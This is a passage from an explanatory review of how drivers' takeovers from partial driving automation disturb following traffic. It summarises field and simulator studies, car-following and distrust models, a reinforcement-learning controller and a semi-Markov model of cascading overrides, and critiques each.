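| Little change in speed or direction | 67% | 62% | 63 mph |
| Slowed markedly | 24% | 23% | 52 to 58 mph |
| Accelerated strongly from low speed | 6% | 8% | 24 to 26 mph |
| Steered sharply at low speed | 3% | 7% | 12 to 18 mph |

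So about two takeovers in three barely disturb the car behind at first. Takeovers in which the car slows markedly are the most likely to start a wave. In the Autopilot group, speed changed by about 17 mph (7.7 m/s), more than the 6.8 m/s dip in the harsher of the two invented examples earlier. Average peak deceleration was 2.0 m/s² in the Autopilot group and 4.9 m/s² in the Super Cruise group.

Wang and Zhou examined the gap to the vehicle ahead in more detail, using time to collision. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when automation ended. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time-to-collision curve reached its minimum about 1.2 s after disengagement.

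Those figures may sound as if taking over made matters worse, but the arithmetic of time to collision explains part of the fall. Let g be the gap, c the closing speed and b the rate at which braking reduces c. Time to collision, g/c, changes at the rate

−1 + g b / c²

Time to collision rises only when the braking rate b exceeds c²/g, where c is the closing speed and g is the gap. Half that rate, c²/(2g), is enough to avoid hitting a leader that holds its speed. For a car closing at 5 m/s on a leader 30 m ahead, braking at 0.42 m/s² just avoids a collision, but time to collision keeps falling unless the driver brakes at more than 0.83 m/s². The curve can therefore fall even when the driver slows gently and in good time. The recordings also can't show what would have happened if the automation had stayed on.

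Wang and Zhou treated these conflicts as resolved when the car stopped closing on its leader, or when time to collision returned to its earlier level, for at least a second. The median conflict lasted about 2.1 s, and about three-quarters ended within 5 s. Both figures are estimates, because in 772 of the 2,031 cases the sensors lost the vehicle ahead before the conflict ended. Drivers braked briefly around the moment of disengagement but kept steering for several seconds. They used the accelerator more towards the end of the clip, probably to regain speed.

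### A model of the driver who has just taken over

To describe the braking, Wang and Zhou fitted a car-following law that Gazis, Herman and Rothery published in 1961. In the notation used earlier, with v for the car's speed, u for the leader's and g for the gap, the fitted version is

a = 3.21 v^0.74 (u − v) / g^1.22

The driver responds to the speed difference and gap from 0.34 s earlier, a delay that also includes lags in the car and the signal processing. Wang and Zhou fitted the law to 822 takeovers in which the car had been closing on a vehicle and kept following it for at least five seconds. They tested it on drivers whose data they had not used for the fit. When the law was given the actual motion of the vehicle ahead, its typical error in the gap over five seconds was 1.34 m. Two other standard models, the Intelligent Driver Model and Gipps' model, had errors of 1.35 m and 1.49 m,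 so these data don't show that one law is best.

The fit allows a rough comparison with ACC. At 30 m/s and a gap of 35 m, the formula multiplies the speed difference by 0.52 s⁻¹. Gunter and colleagues fitted seven production ACC systems and found corresponding gains of 0.10 to 0.29 s⁻¹. A driver who has just taken over while closing on the vehicle ahead therefore responds to the speed difference roughly two to five times as strongly as those systems did. This somewhat overstates the contrast, because the ACC law also has a separate term for the gap and was fitted to calmer driving.

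The 1961 law has no preferred gap, so a driver who obeyed it would match the leader's speed and then stay at whatever distance was left. The law can describe the braking that follows a takeover, but not the later phase in which the driver settles at a comfortable distance. That later phase produced the 17 m shift in the earlier example. If it takes about ten seconds, as that example assumed, the clips end just as the driver finishes settling.

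The data on re-engagement are also thin. In 34 of the 2,031 closing cases, the driver switched the system back on within five seconds, before the conflict had ended. Schwager and colleagues told their drivers to switch the system back on after every takeover, so their data cannot show how long drivers would otherwise have waited. The design of the system probably matters too. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, describes a survey of 1,260 owners. Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on while the driver adjusts the steering within the lane. Alexandra Mueller, who led the survey, suggests that systems that switch off whenever the driver steers may discourage drivers from intervening, because reactivating them is a nuisance.

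### Preference, system limits and danger

Weighting each driver equally, Schwager and colleagues attributed 53.7% of interventions in the German study to driver preference, 27.7% to situations the system could not handle, such as red lights and junctions where the driver had to give way, and 12.3% to wrong information from sensors or maps. The rest were accidental, unexplained or miscellaneous.

Drivers rarely complained about following distance. They adjusted ACC's behaviour in 1.1% of interventions, mostly in stop-and-go traffic, where they pressed the accelerator to close a gap because the system was "too sluggish". Sensing errors caused 7.0% of interventions. In almost half of these, ACC had failed to detect a vehicle, which forces the driver to brake late. In about a quarter, ACC was still reacting to a vehicle that had turned off or changed lanes. The driver then accelerates to cancel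 braking that the driver behind has already seen.

Many motorway takeovers happen because the car is about to exit. Of the takeovers that Yang and colleagues classed as braking, 42% with Super Cruise and 50% with Autopilot came less than a minute before the car reached a slip road or a smaller road. With Super Cruise, the exit came on average 14.5 s after a braking takeover, compared with 30 s after an uneventful one. The car disturbs the traffic behind it by slowing, but soon leaves that line of traffic.

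Drivers also switch off automation ahead of bad weather, roadworks, poor roads, emergency vehicles and curves, according to *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), a study of Tesla users. Yang and colleagues summarise interviews in which Tesla drivers also mentioned harsh braking, being stuck behind a slower vehicle, and places where lanes merge or split. In *Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022), which used data from only two drivers, even small speed changes and turns of the steering wheel were associated with Autopilot disengagements.

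Late braking by the automation is harder to detect, because it requires an estimate of what a person would have done. Wang and Zhou got this estimate by running their fitted law for one second from the car's recorded state. They then compared the predicted ratio of closing speed to gap with the real one. When the real ratio was higher, the car was closing faster, relative to the gap, than the modelled driver would have allowed. Each excess of 0.01 s⁻¹, equivalent to 0.35 m/s of closing speed at a gap of 35 m, raised the odds of disengagement in the next quarter-second by about 20%. Adding this measure to a model that already used speed and closing rate improved its predictions only slightly. Drivers seem to step in when the car brakes later than they would, but this explains only some takeovers.

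Wang and Zhou found signs of danger in few takeovers above 3 m/s. Time to collision fell below 2 s in 142 of the 3,662 cases where they could measure it, or about 4%. Drivers braked harder than 5 m/s² in 85 of 5,781, or 1.5%. The reviewers then examined 749 cases that stood out for low margins, hard braking or abrupt steering. In 43% the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead, and in 11% another vehicle had cut in. In nearly a third of the rapid-closing cases, the vehicle ahead was visible on video but missing, late or wrong in the logged data.

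The rapid-closing cases would be the hardest on a follower. Median peak deceleration was 3.3 m/s², and 17% of drivers exceeded 5 m/s². The ACC that Milanés and Shladover tested could not brake harder than 2.8 m/s², so a follower with a similar system could not match even the median deceleration unless its driver or emergency braking intervened.

### How long drivers take after a request

Takeover time usually means the time between a request to take over and the driver's action. An override has no starting signal, so this time can't be measured. Most takeover research has studied responses to requests in simulators. The standard summary, Zhang and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, found takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 s, with a long tail of slow responses. It showed that they depend on the time available, the urgency, the form of the request and what else the driver is doing.

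For *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (2018), Russell, Blanco and colleagues measured responses on real roads by lending cars to 120 drivers for four weeks each. They analysed 118 steering requests that the cars made when the driver's hands were off the wheel. In 83 cases the driver put a hand back within five seconds, after 1.79 s on average. In the other 35 the driver did not do so within five seconds, so the average covers only the quicker responses. Because the requests concerned steering and only two drivers reacted first by braking, most of the cars probably hardly changed speed.

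Newer experiments on level 3 driving look at what happens after the driver takes control. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, put 57 people in a simulated car travelling at 100 km/h. Each took over nine times, after a warning 7 s before the car would have reached a crash blocking the lane. Nobody collided. Drivers braked harder in denser traffic, when more cars are close behind. Those with five or six seconds left after taking control braked more gently than those with less. Many wanted a longer warning. Based on the fitted trend, someone who takes 2 s to respond would want about 7.9 s in total.

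Even a driver who responds promptly may control the car poorly at first. In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) modelled the first seconds with three human limits: errors in judging distance, a strong aversion to fast-approaching objects, and a delay before acting. They tested the model on 41 drivers in a vehicle-in-the-loop setup, which links a vehicle to simulated traffic. A version that kept re-estimating these limits from the driver's actions warned of hazardous takeovers earlier than one with fixed values, which suggests that the limits change during a single takeover.

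These results apply only partly to overrides, because a driver who overrides has already decided to act and is usually watching the road. The virtual-reality study *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) found that drivers' responses varied more when they chose to take over than when they had to. A traffic model that uses the average response to a takeover request for every override will therefore miss much of this variation.

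### The vehicles behind are missing

These naturalistic datasets describe the overriding car and sometimes the vehicle ahead, but not the vehicles behind. Wang and Zhou had a front-facing camera and tracked the vehicle in front. Yang and colleagues used cameras that faced the driver and the road ahead, and Schwager and colleagues had the car's data and the drivers' spoken notes. None of these sources can show whether the car behind braked harder than the overriding car, or whether the driver behind also took over. They contain the overriding car's speed throughout the takeover, which researchers can feed into a simulation of the cars behind.

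## How far does one override travel through the cars behind?

Zhong and colleagues traced the disturbance further back than road recordings allow. They recorded people overriding an automated car in a driving simulator, then fed the car's motion into a computer model that simulated five human drivers behind it. In the model, the disturbance grew from each follower to the next, and much faster than when the automation stayed on. The study appeared as a preprint in 2024, and the journal *Transportation Research Part C* published a version in 2025 as *Human-automated vehicle interactions*.

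### Overrides in a simulated work zone

Forty-eight people drove a fixed simulator at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each driver travelled on a two-lane highway with roadworks in the left lane and came up behind another vehicle before reaching the roadworks. That vehicle followed the same programmed speeds every time, holding steady, slowing down and then regaining speed.

Each person drove the route three times, for about three minutes each time. The first drive was manual, to record how that person normally followed another car. In the other two, the car drove itself, once aggressively and once conservatively, and the driver could switch the automation off or on with a button on the steering wheel.

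Zhong and colleagues asked the drivers to imagine they had to reach a work meeting in under three minutes. A display showed whether they were on schedule. Drivers who arrived late lost part of a cash bonus, and those who crashed, or exceeded 60 mph while driving manually, lost all of it. The bonus made slow automation costly, but it also gave drivers a reason to be careful after taking over. The following car's steady speed was 26.2 m/s, or about 59 mph, so a driver who took over and sped up even slightly risked the whole bonus.

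Zhong and colleagues report 34 takeovers in 48 automated scenarios (71%), 19 under the conservative setting and 15 under the aggressive one. They excluded four cases in which a driver changed lanes while driving manually and one in which the driver took over while the car was still getting up to speed, which left 29 takeovers.

The paper's totals are inconsistent. Removing five cases from 48 leaves 43, but the paper gives 44. If 48 people each made two automated drives, there should have been 96 scenarios. If all 96 took place, 34 takeovers would be a rate of 35%. These discrepancies make the 71% a poor guide to how readily people override, but they don't affect the 29 recorded overrides used in the rest of the study.

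### How distrust builds up to an override

Zhong and colleagues use Kamaraj and Lee's 2022 model to describe when a driver takes over. In this model, the driver keeps a running total of evidence against the automation and overrides it when the total passes a personal threshold.

Ten times a second, the model compares the automated car with what the same driver would have done. It takes the difference in the gap to the vehicle ahead, the difference in speed relative to that vehicle, and how late the driver would arrive at the current speed. Arriving early adds nothing. The model puts each mismatch on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1, multiplies it by a weight that reflects how much this driver cares about it, and adds the results to get an overall mismatch U. The weights sum to one. The running total E then changes by

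E(new) = E(old) + d U + noise

The number d sets how quickly the driver accumulates distrust, and the noise stands for random variation.

This short run uses invented numbers. The driver's total starts at 5, and the driver overrides when it reaches 50. The rate d is 1, and there is no noise. The weights are 0.5 for the gap, 0.3 for speed and 0.2 for lateness, and the corresponding full scales are 50 m, 10 m/s and 30 s.

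| | Steady following | Recovering from a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch in gap | 15 m (0.3) | 25 m (0.5) |
| Mismatch in speed | 1 m/s (0.1) | 3 m/s (0.3) |
| Lateness | 6 s (0.2) | 12 s (0.4) |
| Overall mismatch U | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Distrust added per second | 2.2 | 4.2 |

After 10 s of steady following, the total is 27. If the vehicle ahead then speeds up again after a slowdown and the automation is slow to keep up, the total reaches 50 at about 15.5 s and the driver overrides. With steady following throughout, the driver would have overridden at 20.5 s.

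Only noise reduces distrust in the model. A driver with a mismatch of only 0.05 would still override after 90 s. That may be reasonable for a three-minute drive under time pressure, but for an hour's commute the model would predict that almost everyone eventually overrides, however well the car drives.

To estimate the parameters, Zhong and colleagues drew thousands of random sets of values, simulated the build-up of distrust with each, and kept the sets whose takeover times came close to the recorded ones. A driver's initial distrust of the automation made little difference. Sets with a faster build-up also tended to have a higher threshold, but this pattern may have little to do with how people behave, because the time of an override depends mostly on the threshold divided by the rate. Doubling both gives nearly the same time, so takeover times alone can't separate them.

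Zhong and colleagues infer that a driver's distrust comes mainly from one kind of mismatch, because the weights moved in opposite directions. But weights that must sum to one would tend to move in opposite directions anyway.

### What the override did to five simulated followers

In the typical cases that Zhong and colleagues present, the car slowed sharply when the driver took over. In both the aggressive and the conservative setting, it ended up further back than it would have been under automation.

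The drop in speed in the conservative setting is odd, because we might expect a driver who is short of time to speed up after taking over from a cautious car. The button may explain part of the drop, because a driver who presses it with both feet off the pedals loses speed until they press the accelerator. Wang and Zhou's recordings showed that on real roads, drivers closing on a vehicle usually start by braking.

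Zhong and colleagues then simulated five human drivers behind the overriding car, all starting at that car's steady speed of 26.2 m/s. For each follower, they randomly picked one of four standard car-following models, with a 70% chance of one model and a 10% chance of each of the others. They drew the model's settings at random from values fitted to NGSIM, a public set of vehicle recordings from US highways. They ran the simulation 3,000 times with the overrides and 3,000 times without, and averaged the results.

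They measured the disturbance at each car by its L2 norm, which is calculated by squaring the difference between the car's speed and the steady speed at every moment, adding up the squares over the whole run, and taking the square root. Squaring makes deep dips count for more than shallow ones. For the driver in the earlier example who opens up an extra 17 m, the sum before the square root is 39 m²/s if the driver takes 10 s and 77 m²/s if it takes 5 s.

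The overrides significantly raised the overriding car's norm, which then grew much faster through the five followers than it did without an override. The vehicle in front slowed down in both sets of runs, so the comparison isolates the effect of the override. Because the simulation included only five followers, it can't show where the disturbance would have died out or whether it would have grown until cars came to a full stop.

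Zhong and colleagues conclude that overrides start substantial disturbances "in most cases". That is probably too strong for ordinary driving. Yang and colleagues found that about two in three takeovers in ordinary driving barely changed the car's motion. The simulator drivers were following a vehicle that slowed down, with money at stake, and many took over at an awkward moment.

### Taking over while traffic recovers

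Takeovers surged between 30 and 50 s into the run, as the cars were getting back up to speed after the programmed slowdown. An override also changed the car's motion most during this recovery. Zhong and colleagues show the effect with an example and don't separate its causes, but simple arithmetic explains much of it.

Suppose a driver takes over and the car brakes at 1 m/s² for 3 s. If the car had been holding 26.2 m/s, it ends up 3 m/s slower than it would have been without the override. If it had been recovering speed, accelerating at 1 m/s² from 20 m/s, it ends up 6 m/s slower, at 17 m/s instead of 23 m/s.

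The L2 norm widens the difference further because it squares speed errors, and the recovering car was already below the steady speed. At the end of the 3 s, the override has added 9 to the cruising car's squared speed error and 74 to the recovering car's. Part of the reported effect therefore comes from how the study measures disturbance.

The cars behind also have a harder task, because they were accelerating with the car in front and continue to do so until they respond to its braking. If the car in front brakes at 1 m/s², a follower accelerating at 1 m/s² with a reaction time of 1 s is closing at 2 m/s when it responds, compared with 1 m/s if it had been cruising. It then has to brake harder or end up with a smaller gap.

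Mismatch also builds up fastest during the recovery from a slowdown, at least with a sluggish controller, so drivers are likely to override when doing so most disrupts the traffic behind. A carmaker could address this without a new theory of trust by making ACC accelerate out of a slowdown more as its drivers would.

### Would other followers respond in the same way?

The experiment measured how much speed the overriding car lost. The growth of that loss in the cars behind came from the follower models, which Zhong and colleagues chose because they reproduce real human driving. The paper describes human drivers as "notoriously string unstable", so almost any dip in speed will grow as it passes through followers modeled on them.

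Real drivers don't always behave like that. Small disturbances faded in the 25-car line that Zhou and colleagues studied, which they attribute to extra-large gaps between cars. Such gaps also appear in the NGSIM recordings, from which Zhong and colleagues took their follower settings, so researchers can use the same data to model drivers as either amplifying or absorbing disturbances, depending on what they fit to it. But the 25 cars drove at about 39 km/h, compared with 94 km/h in the override study, and nobody in that line braked as sharply as a driver might after an override. Gaps large enough to absorb a small disturbance could be too small to absorb a large one.

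Automated followers might do better or worse, since they don't all drive alike. Mohammadian, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of drivers' take-over manoeuvres on automated vehicles' traffic flow dynamics*, put simulated automated cars behind real people in a driving simulator. After about ten minutes of steady driving, the two vehicles ahead slowed down. In one version, participants were solving riddles with pen and paper when the system asked them to take over. One participant responded late and then reacted sharply, which forced the automated car behind into full stop-and-go driving. Another took over in reasonable time and set off a much weaker wave.

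These are two example runs from a conference abstract. The statistical analysis is still to come, and the drivers took over in response to a request. The runs do show that a poor takeover can disrupt a following car, whether it is automated or driven by a human. They also suggest that how the driver takes over matters a great deal, which an average over 3,000 runs does not show.

*Traffic capacity constraints from level 3 control transitions* (2025), a simulation study from the German Aerospace Center, models a longer line. In one experiment, up to 32 identical cars on ACC reach the same point on the road, and each in turn prompts its driver to take over. Every car widens its gap before the handover, and the speed losses add up along the line. The first follower starts to slow before its own takeover request, and from the 20th car onwards the cars have to brake harder than intended. Thirty-two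 cars was the longest line in which the last car could still avoid stopping.

The accumulation there comes from many handovers, so it is weak evidence of how far the effect of a single one travels. If every driver opens an extra 17 m of gap, the tenth car to do so falls 170 m behind where it would have been, compared with 17 m after a single override.

The propagation result has other limitations. Participants were free to switch the automation back on, but the model covers only the first takeover and assumes that the driver then stays in manual control. A driver who switched it back on after ten seconds would change speed again, perhaps to reopen or close a gap. The simulated followers have no automation to switch off, so the runs can't show whether one override leads to more.

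The 3,000 repetitions also make the evidence look broader than it is. They average out differences between followers, but all of them start from the same 29 overrides and the same slowdown by the vehicle ahead. If that vehicle had braked harder, or not at all, drivers might have taken over at different times and in different ways. The followers also stay in a single lane, so none changes lanes to avoid the slower car, and nobody cuts into the gap it opens.

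### A controller that drives more like its driver

If drivers override because the car doesn't drive as they would, one remedy is to make it drive more like them. Zhong and colleagues trained a car-following controller by reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a numerical reward after each action and learns by trial and error which actions bring more reward over time. Their method, soft actor-critic, trains one neural network to choose the car's acceleration and another to estimate how much reward that choice will bring. It also rewards some randomness in the choices so that the program keeps trying different actions.

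The controller practised in a simulated group of three, with a human-driven car ahead and another behind. Ten times a second it received the gaps, the relative speeds and the three mismatches from the distrust model, and chose an acceleration. Its reward was the negative of the sum of these penalties, with weights calculated from the published settings:

| Penalty | Weight |
|---|---|
| Mismatch U with the driver's own style | 1 |
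| Automated car's speed error, divided by that of the car ahead | 0.75 |
| Following car's speed error, divided by that of the automated car | 0.5 |
| A gap of zero or less | 5 |
| A speed of 60 mph or more | 5 |

The first two penalties conflict. A controller that copied its driver perfectly would have no mismatch, but it would amplify disturbances as much as the driver does. If copying gives a speed error 1.35 times that of the car ahead, the amplification penalty is 0.75 × 1.35, or 1.01. A smoother style that passes the disturbance on unchanged has a penalty of 0.75 plus whatever mismatch the driver perceives. Ignoring the car behind, smoother driving therefore earns more reward if the mismatch is below about 0.26, and copying the driver earns more if it is above that. The published weights determine how much stability the car gives up to keep its driver content, and another designer could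 reasonably choose different ones.

Zhong and colleagues trained the controller on 80% of their driving data and fitted parameter sets, and training settled after about 20,000 practice runs. They then tested it on the remaining 20% in 2,000 simulations, with four more human-driven cars at the back. Simulated drivers overrode it more than 12% less often than the controller from the driving simulator, and more than 30% less often than a linear controller fitted to recordings of real automated cars. The speed errors were also smaller and stayed stable along the line.

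In one test run, the driver never overrode the new controller, but overrode the linear one after 24.1 s and the simulator's own controller after 47 s. In another, the driver overrode all three, and the handover from the new controller was by far the smoothest. This makes sense, because a driver has less to correct after taking over if the car was already driving much as they would. The smoother handover may be the more useful result, since it would help the cars behind even when the controller fails to prevent an override.

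The reduction in overrides is less impressive than it sounds, because any controller that had learned from its training should have done well in this test. Training rewarded the controller for keeping the mismatch low, and the simulated drivers in the test overrode when accumulated mismatch became too high. The test used new parameters but kept the same model of distrust and the same vehicle ahead. No one has reported riding in a car driven by this controller, and Zhong and colleagues say the work needs checking against real-world data.

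How similar two driving styles feel to a driver may not match the similarity the formula measures. *Comparing Subjective Similarity of Automated Driving Styles to Objective Distance-Based Similarity* reports that a simple numerical distance between two styles predicted how similar people felt them to be as the car approached an intersection, but not as it drove away. Cars usually speed up when leaving an intersection, as they do when recovering from a slowdown, so the formula may be least reliable when overrides matter most. Some people may also want a car to drive more cautiously than they do, so copying their driving style could cause overrides.

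### Does discouraging overrides cost safety?

A system built to reduce overrides might also reduce those that drivers make for good reasons. Zhong and colleagues raise this objection, along with the loss of the driver's freedom to act. They reply that their controller aims to prevent only unnecessary interventions, by changing how the car drives, and that the driver can still take over at any time. When the driver does, the disturbance is smaller than with the other controllers. They add that unstable traffic is also dangerous, because stop-and-go waves can lead to rear-end collisions.

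The reply is convincing about the driver's freedom, because the controller doesn't lock the driver out, stiffen the pedals or delay the handover. A driver who is content with the car loses nothing by not overriding it.

It is weaker on safety, because the model does not distinguish necessary overrides from unnecessary ones. The simulated drivers respond to mismatches in gap, speed and arrival time, not to a child at the kerb or a lorry that the radar has missed. Even with every mismatch at its maximum, the driver in the worked example would need 4.5 s to get from a total of 5 to the threshold of 50, which is far too long in an emergency. The model describes overrides that result from growing dissatisfaction, and the 12% and 30% reductions apply only to those. They do not show whether someone used to a car that drives just as they would is slower to step in when it makes a mistake.

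The reward doesn't ensure a safe gap either. It penalises the gap only when it reaches zero, which means a collision, so following at 1 m is penalised no more than following at 30 m unless the driver would have kept a different distance. The controller also discounts later rewards and penalties by 10% for each 0.1 s step, so a crash 2 s away counts for only about 12% of its full penalty. The mismatch term may keep the car at a sensible distance, since most drivers don't follow at 1 m. But the gap then depends on the drivers the controller copies, so a carmaker would want a separate minimum gap that applies whatever the driver's habits.

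## Can one override lead the drivers behind to override too?

Researchers have proposed that it can, but the road evidence covers only parts of the process. They suggest that an override makes a car slow down or change its gap, and the next car's automation then fails to cope or responds in a way its driver dislikes. That driver takes over too, which disturbs the car behind. Li, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Cascading Driver Interventions in Partially Automated Traffic*, call this a cascading effect and calculate what it could do to traffic flow.

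| Link in the chain | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An override changes the car's speed | Measured on roads |
| ACC in the cars behind amplifies the change | Measured on roads and tracks, behind a controlled leader |
| Drivers take over when their car closes on the one ahead faster than they would | Measured on roads, as a statistical association |
| A driver overrides because the driver ahead did | Assumed, or produced by fixed rules in simulations |

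Evidence for the first link includes a road experiment in peak-hour traffic on the A99 in Munich. *Adaptations in driver behaviour characteristics during control transitions* (Varotto, Farah and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment, which recorded people driving a BMW whose ACC worked in stop-and-go traffic. Speed fell significantly after drivers switched the ACC off and rose significantly after they overrode it with the accelerator. Only switching it off makes the car behind close up, so that is more likely to start a chain of overrides.

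The evidence for the third link is the association Wang and Zhou found between late braking by the automation and disengagement. But their recordings don't show why the vehicle ahead was slower. Its driver may have overridden ACC, or may have been driving manually all along and braked for a queue.

Gunter and colleagues tested a line of production cars in which a slowdown grew as it passed from car to car, forcing the last driver to take over. This comes closer to showing that one override can lead to another, but no override caused the initial slowdown.

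The effect on the next driver could also be delayed. In Zhong and colleagues' distrust model, a slowdown ahead can bring forward an override that would have happened anyway. Several drivers in a row may also take over for a shared reason, such as roadworks or heavy rain. Counting successive takeovers would therefore overstate how many an earlier override caused.

### The semi-Markov model

Li and colleagues divide traffic into cars that people always drive manually and cars that can switch between manual and automated driving. The switching rate in each direction depends on whether the car ahead is driven manually or automatically, which gives four rates. At a rate of 0.5 per second, a driver who is free to switch starts switching after 2 s on average.

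Once a switch starts, the car stays in its old mode for a 3 s lockout while the system checks that the driver is ready or that conditions suit automation. An ordinary Markov chain cannot represent this fixed wait, because the chance of leaving a state does not depend on how long the car has been in it. A semi-Markov chain lets the chance depend on that time, but is harder to analyse.

Li and colleagues solve this by splitting each lockout into 200 short stages. Each stage lasts a random time averaging 0.015 s, with a constant chance of ending at any moment. The whole lockout then averages 3 s with a standard deviation of only 0.21 s, which is close to a fixed wait. The result is an ordinary Markov chain with 402 states, 201 for each mode.

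Because the model does not track which car follows which, it sets the chance that a car is following a manually driven one equal to the share of all traffic in manual mode. One override therefore makes every switchable car very slightly more likely to change mode, rather than specifically affecting the car directly behind. The model can estimate how many drivers end up in manual mode, but not how many cars back the effect of a single override reaches.

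Li and colleagues prove that the traffic has at least one equilibrium, where the flow of drivers into manual equals the flow out. To test whether traffic always returns to it, they write the differences between the current and equilibrium shares as a vector z. One matrix, M0, describes the switching when every leader is automated, and another, M1, describes it when every leader is manual. Their condition for global stability is that a single positive definite matrix P satisfies both

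M0ᵀP + P M0 ≺ 0 and M1ᵀP + P M1 ≺ 0

where ≺ 0 means that the matrix on the left is negative definite. The quantity zᵀPz works like a squared distance from equilibrium. The condition makes it shrink at both extremes, and therefore at any mixture of manual and automated leaders. A numerical search found a suitable P across a wide range of rates, lockout times and shares of permanently manual cars.

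The proof has a gap, because it cancels a term that is zero only when the share of manual leaders is already at equilibrium. In the simulations, however, traffic that started from different shares always settled at the same share.

Finally, the model converts the shares into flow. Throughput is the inverse of the average headway, which is the time between successive vehicles passing a point:

flow per hour = 3,600 / average headway in seconds

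A car's headway is its standstill distance divided by its speed, plus its time gap. Li and colleagues use a standstill distance of 5 m and a time gap of 1.0 s for automated driving, and 7 m and 1.5 s for manual driving. At 10 m/s, the headway is 1.5 s for automated driving and 2.2 s for manual driving.

### A simplified case

Leaving out the lockouts and the permanently manual cars makes the model simple enough to solve by hand. Let m be the share of cars in manual mode. Suppose first that drivers ignore the mode of the car ahead, switching to manual at 0.5 per second and back at 0.1 per second. At equilibrium

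0.5 (1 − m) = 0.1 m

so m is 0.5/0.6, or 83%.

Now suppose that the leader matters. These invented rates have the same simple averages, 0.5 and 0.1:

| Car ahead | Rate to manual | Rate back to automated |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0.9 per second | 0.02 per second |
| Automated | 0.1 per second | 0.18 per second |

Since a share m of leaders is manual, the average rate to manual is 0.9m + 0.1(1 − m), and the average rate back is 0.02m + 0.18(1 − m). The equilibrium becomes

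(1 − m)(0.1 + 0.8m) = m (0.18 − 0.16m)

which gives m = 97%. More manual cars mean more manual leaders, which raises the rate at which other drivers leave automation and lowers the rate at which they return.

At 10 m/s, the leader's influence raises the average headway from 2.08 s to 2.18 s and reduces flow from about 1,728 to 1,651 vehicles an hour. If every car were automated, flow would be 2,400. Of the 749 vehicles an hour lost, 672 are due to the high basic rate of switching to manual and only 77 to the leader's influence.

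With any positive rates, the simplified case also has no tipping point. The share of cars in manual, m, must rise when no cars are in manual and fall when all of them are. Its rate of change is quadratic in m, so that rate can cross zero only once in between. One extra override may set off others for a while, but m eventually returns to its earlier value.

The flow would be exactly the same if drivers ignored the leader and switched to manual at 0.88 per second and back at 0.024 per second. Researchers therefore can't tell from steady traffic counts whether overrides spread. They would need to know which drivers took over, and when, relative to the driver ahead.

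Restoring the lockouts changes the shares considerably. In this calculation, a car counts as being in its old mode until the lockout ends.

| Lockouts | Manual share, leader ignored | Manual share, leader matters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 97% |
| 3 s in both directions | 72% | 86% |
| 3 s only before automation resumes | 87% | 98% |

The last row is closest to an override in a level 2 car, where the driver's input takes effect immediately. But Li and colleagues apply the 3 s lockout to voluntary takeovers and remove it only for emergencies.

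### What the full model predicts

Li and colleagues ran the full model at 10 m/s with 20% of cars permanently manual. To represent congestion, they had drivers switch to manual at an average rate of 0.5 per second and back to automation at 0.1 per second. When a manually driven car ahead made drivers much more likely to leave automation, more cars ended up in manual and traffic flow settled at a lower level than when the car ahead did not affect their switching.

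Li and colleagues also tried the opposite pattern, in which drivers tended to take over behind automated cars and slightly preferred to return to automation behind manual ones. Flow fluctuated more at first, by up to 123 vehicles an hour per lane in one set of runs, but settled at a higher level than when the car ahead had no influence. They consider this pattern uncommon in congestion.

When the average rates were reversed to represent free-flowing traffic, the same feedback led drivers to switch to automation. The gain was smaller than the loss in congested traffic because the permanently manual cars kept their longer headways whatever other drivers did.

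In another run, Li and colleagues replaced the constant speed with real highway speeds from the NGSIM recordings. Flow differed between settings by at most about 100 vehicles an hour per lane. Switching had less effect when more cars were permanently manual, because fewer cars could switch. As permanently manual cars rose from 20% to 50% and then 80% of traffic, the range of the fluctuations in flow fell from 120 to 92 and then 47 vehicles an hour per lane.

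### Chosen rates and assumed headways

Li and colleagues chose the rates to compare the cases on equal terms, and they say there are too few real-world data to calibrate them, so these numbers are not forecasts. The model also assumes that the leader influences the drivers behind. The results therefore show what would happen if drivers responded this way, but are not evidence that they do.

The rates are very high. At 0.5 per second plus a 3 s lockout, a driver would use automation for only about 5 s at a time. Super Cruise drivers in the US field study covered about 6.6 miles per engagement. At 60 mph, that takes nearly 400 s, which gives a rate of about 0.0025 per second, 200 times lower. Dividing every rate by 200 would leave the simplified equilibrium unchanged, but traffic would approach it over minutes instead of seconds, and by then the cars might have left the congestion that made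 their drivers take over.

A driver usually can't see whether the car ahead is on ACC, so an override can influence the driver behind only through how the car moves. The model leaves this out because it takes speed as an input that is the same for all cars at any moment, so an override never makes the next car brake. Flow falls in the model only because manual cars keep longer headways.

Even that assumption may be wrong in some traffic. Varotto and colleagues cite road studies in which the average time headway fell from 1.79 s in the ten seconds before drivers deactivated ACC to 1.40 s in the ten seconds after. The drop may partly reflect drivers approaching a slower vehicle rather than the distance they eventually settled at. But *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) found, in simulations based on recorded driving, that a larger share of automated cars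 reduced steady flow at low speeds and raised it at medium and high speeds. If that is right, overrides that spread through slow traffic could increase flow, provided the overrides themselves did not disturb it.

The size of the loss also depends on whether "standstill distance" includes the length of the car, since the formula has no separate term for it. If 5 m and 7 m are only the gaps between stationary bumpers, adding 5 m for the length of each car would reduce the loss in the simplified case from 77 to 51 vehicles an hour.

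### Successive takeovers in a simulated line

*Realistic car-following models for microscopic simulation* (Xiao, Wang and van Arem, 2017), a study from Delft University of Technology, combines Milanés and Shladover's ACC and CACC models with a standard model of human driving. The cars' simulated motion determines when drivers take over. A driver takes over when closing at more than 15 m/s on a vehicle less than 150 m ahead. A collision warning also makes the driver take over, and the car brakes after a 1 s delay.

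In one test, a line of ACC cars travelling at 30 m/s approached a slower or stationary vehicle. The table shows how long after the start of the approach each driver took over.

| Closing speed | First driver | Second driver | Third driver |
|---|---|---|---|
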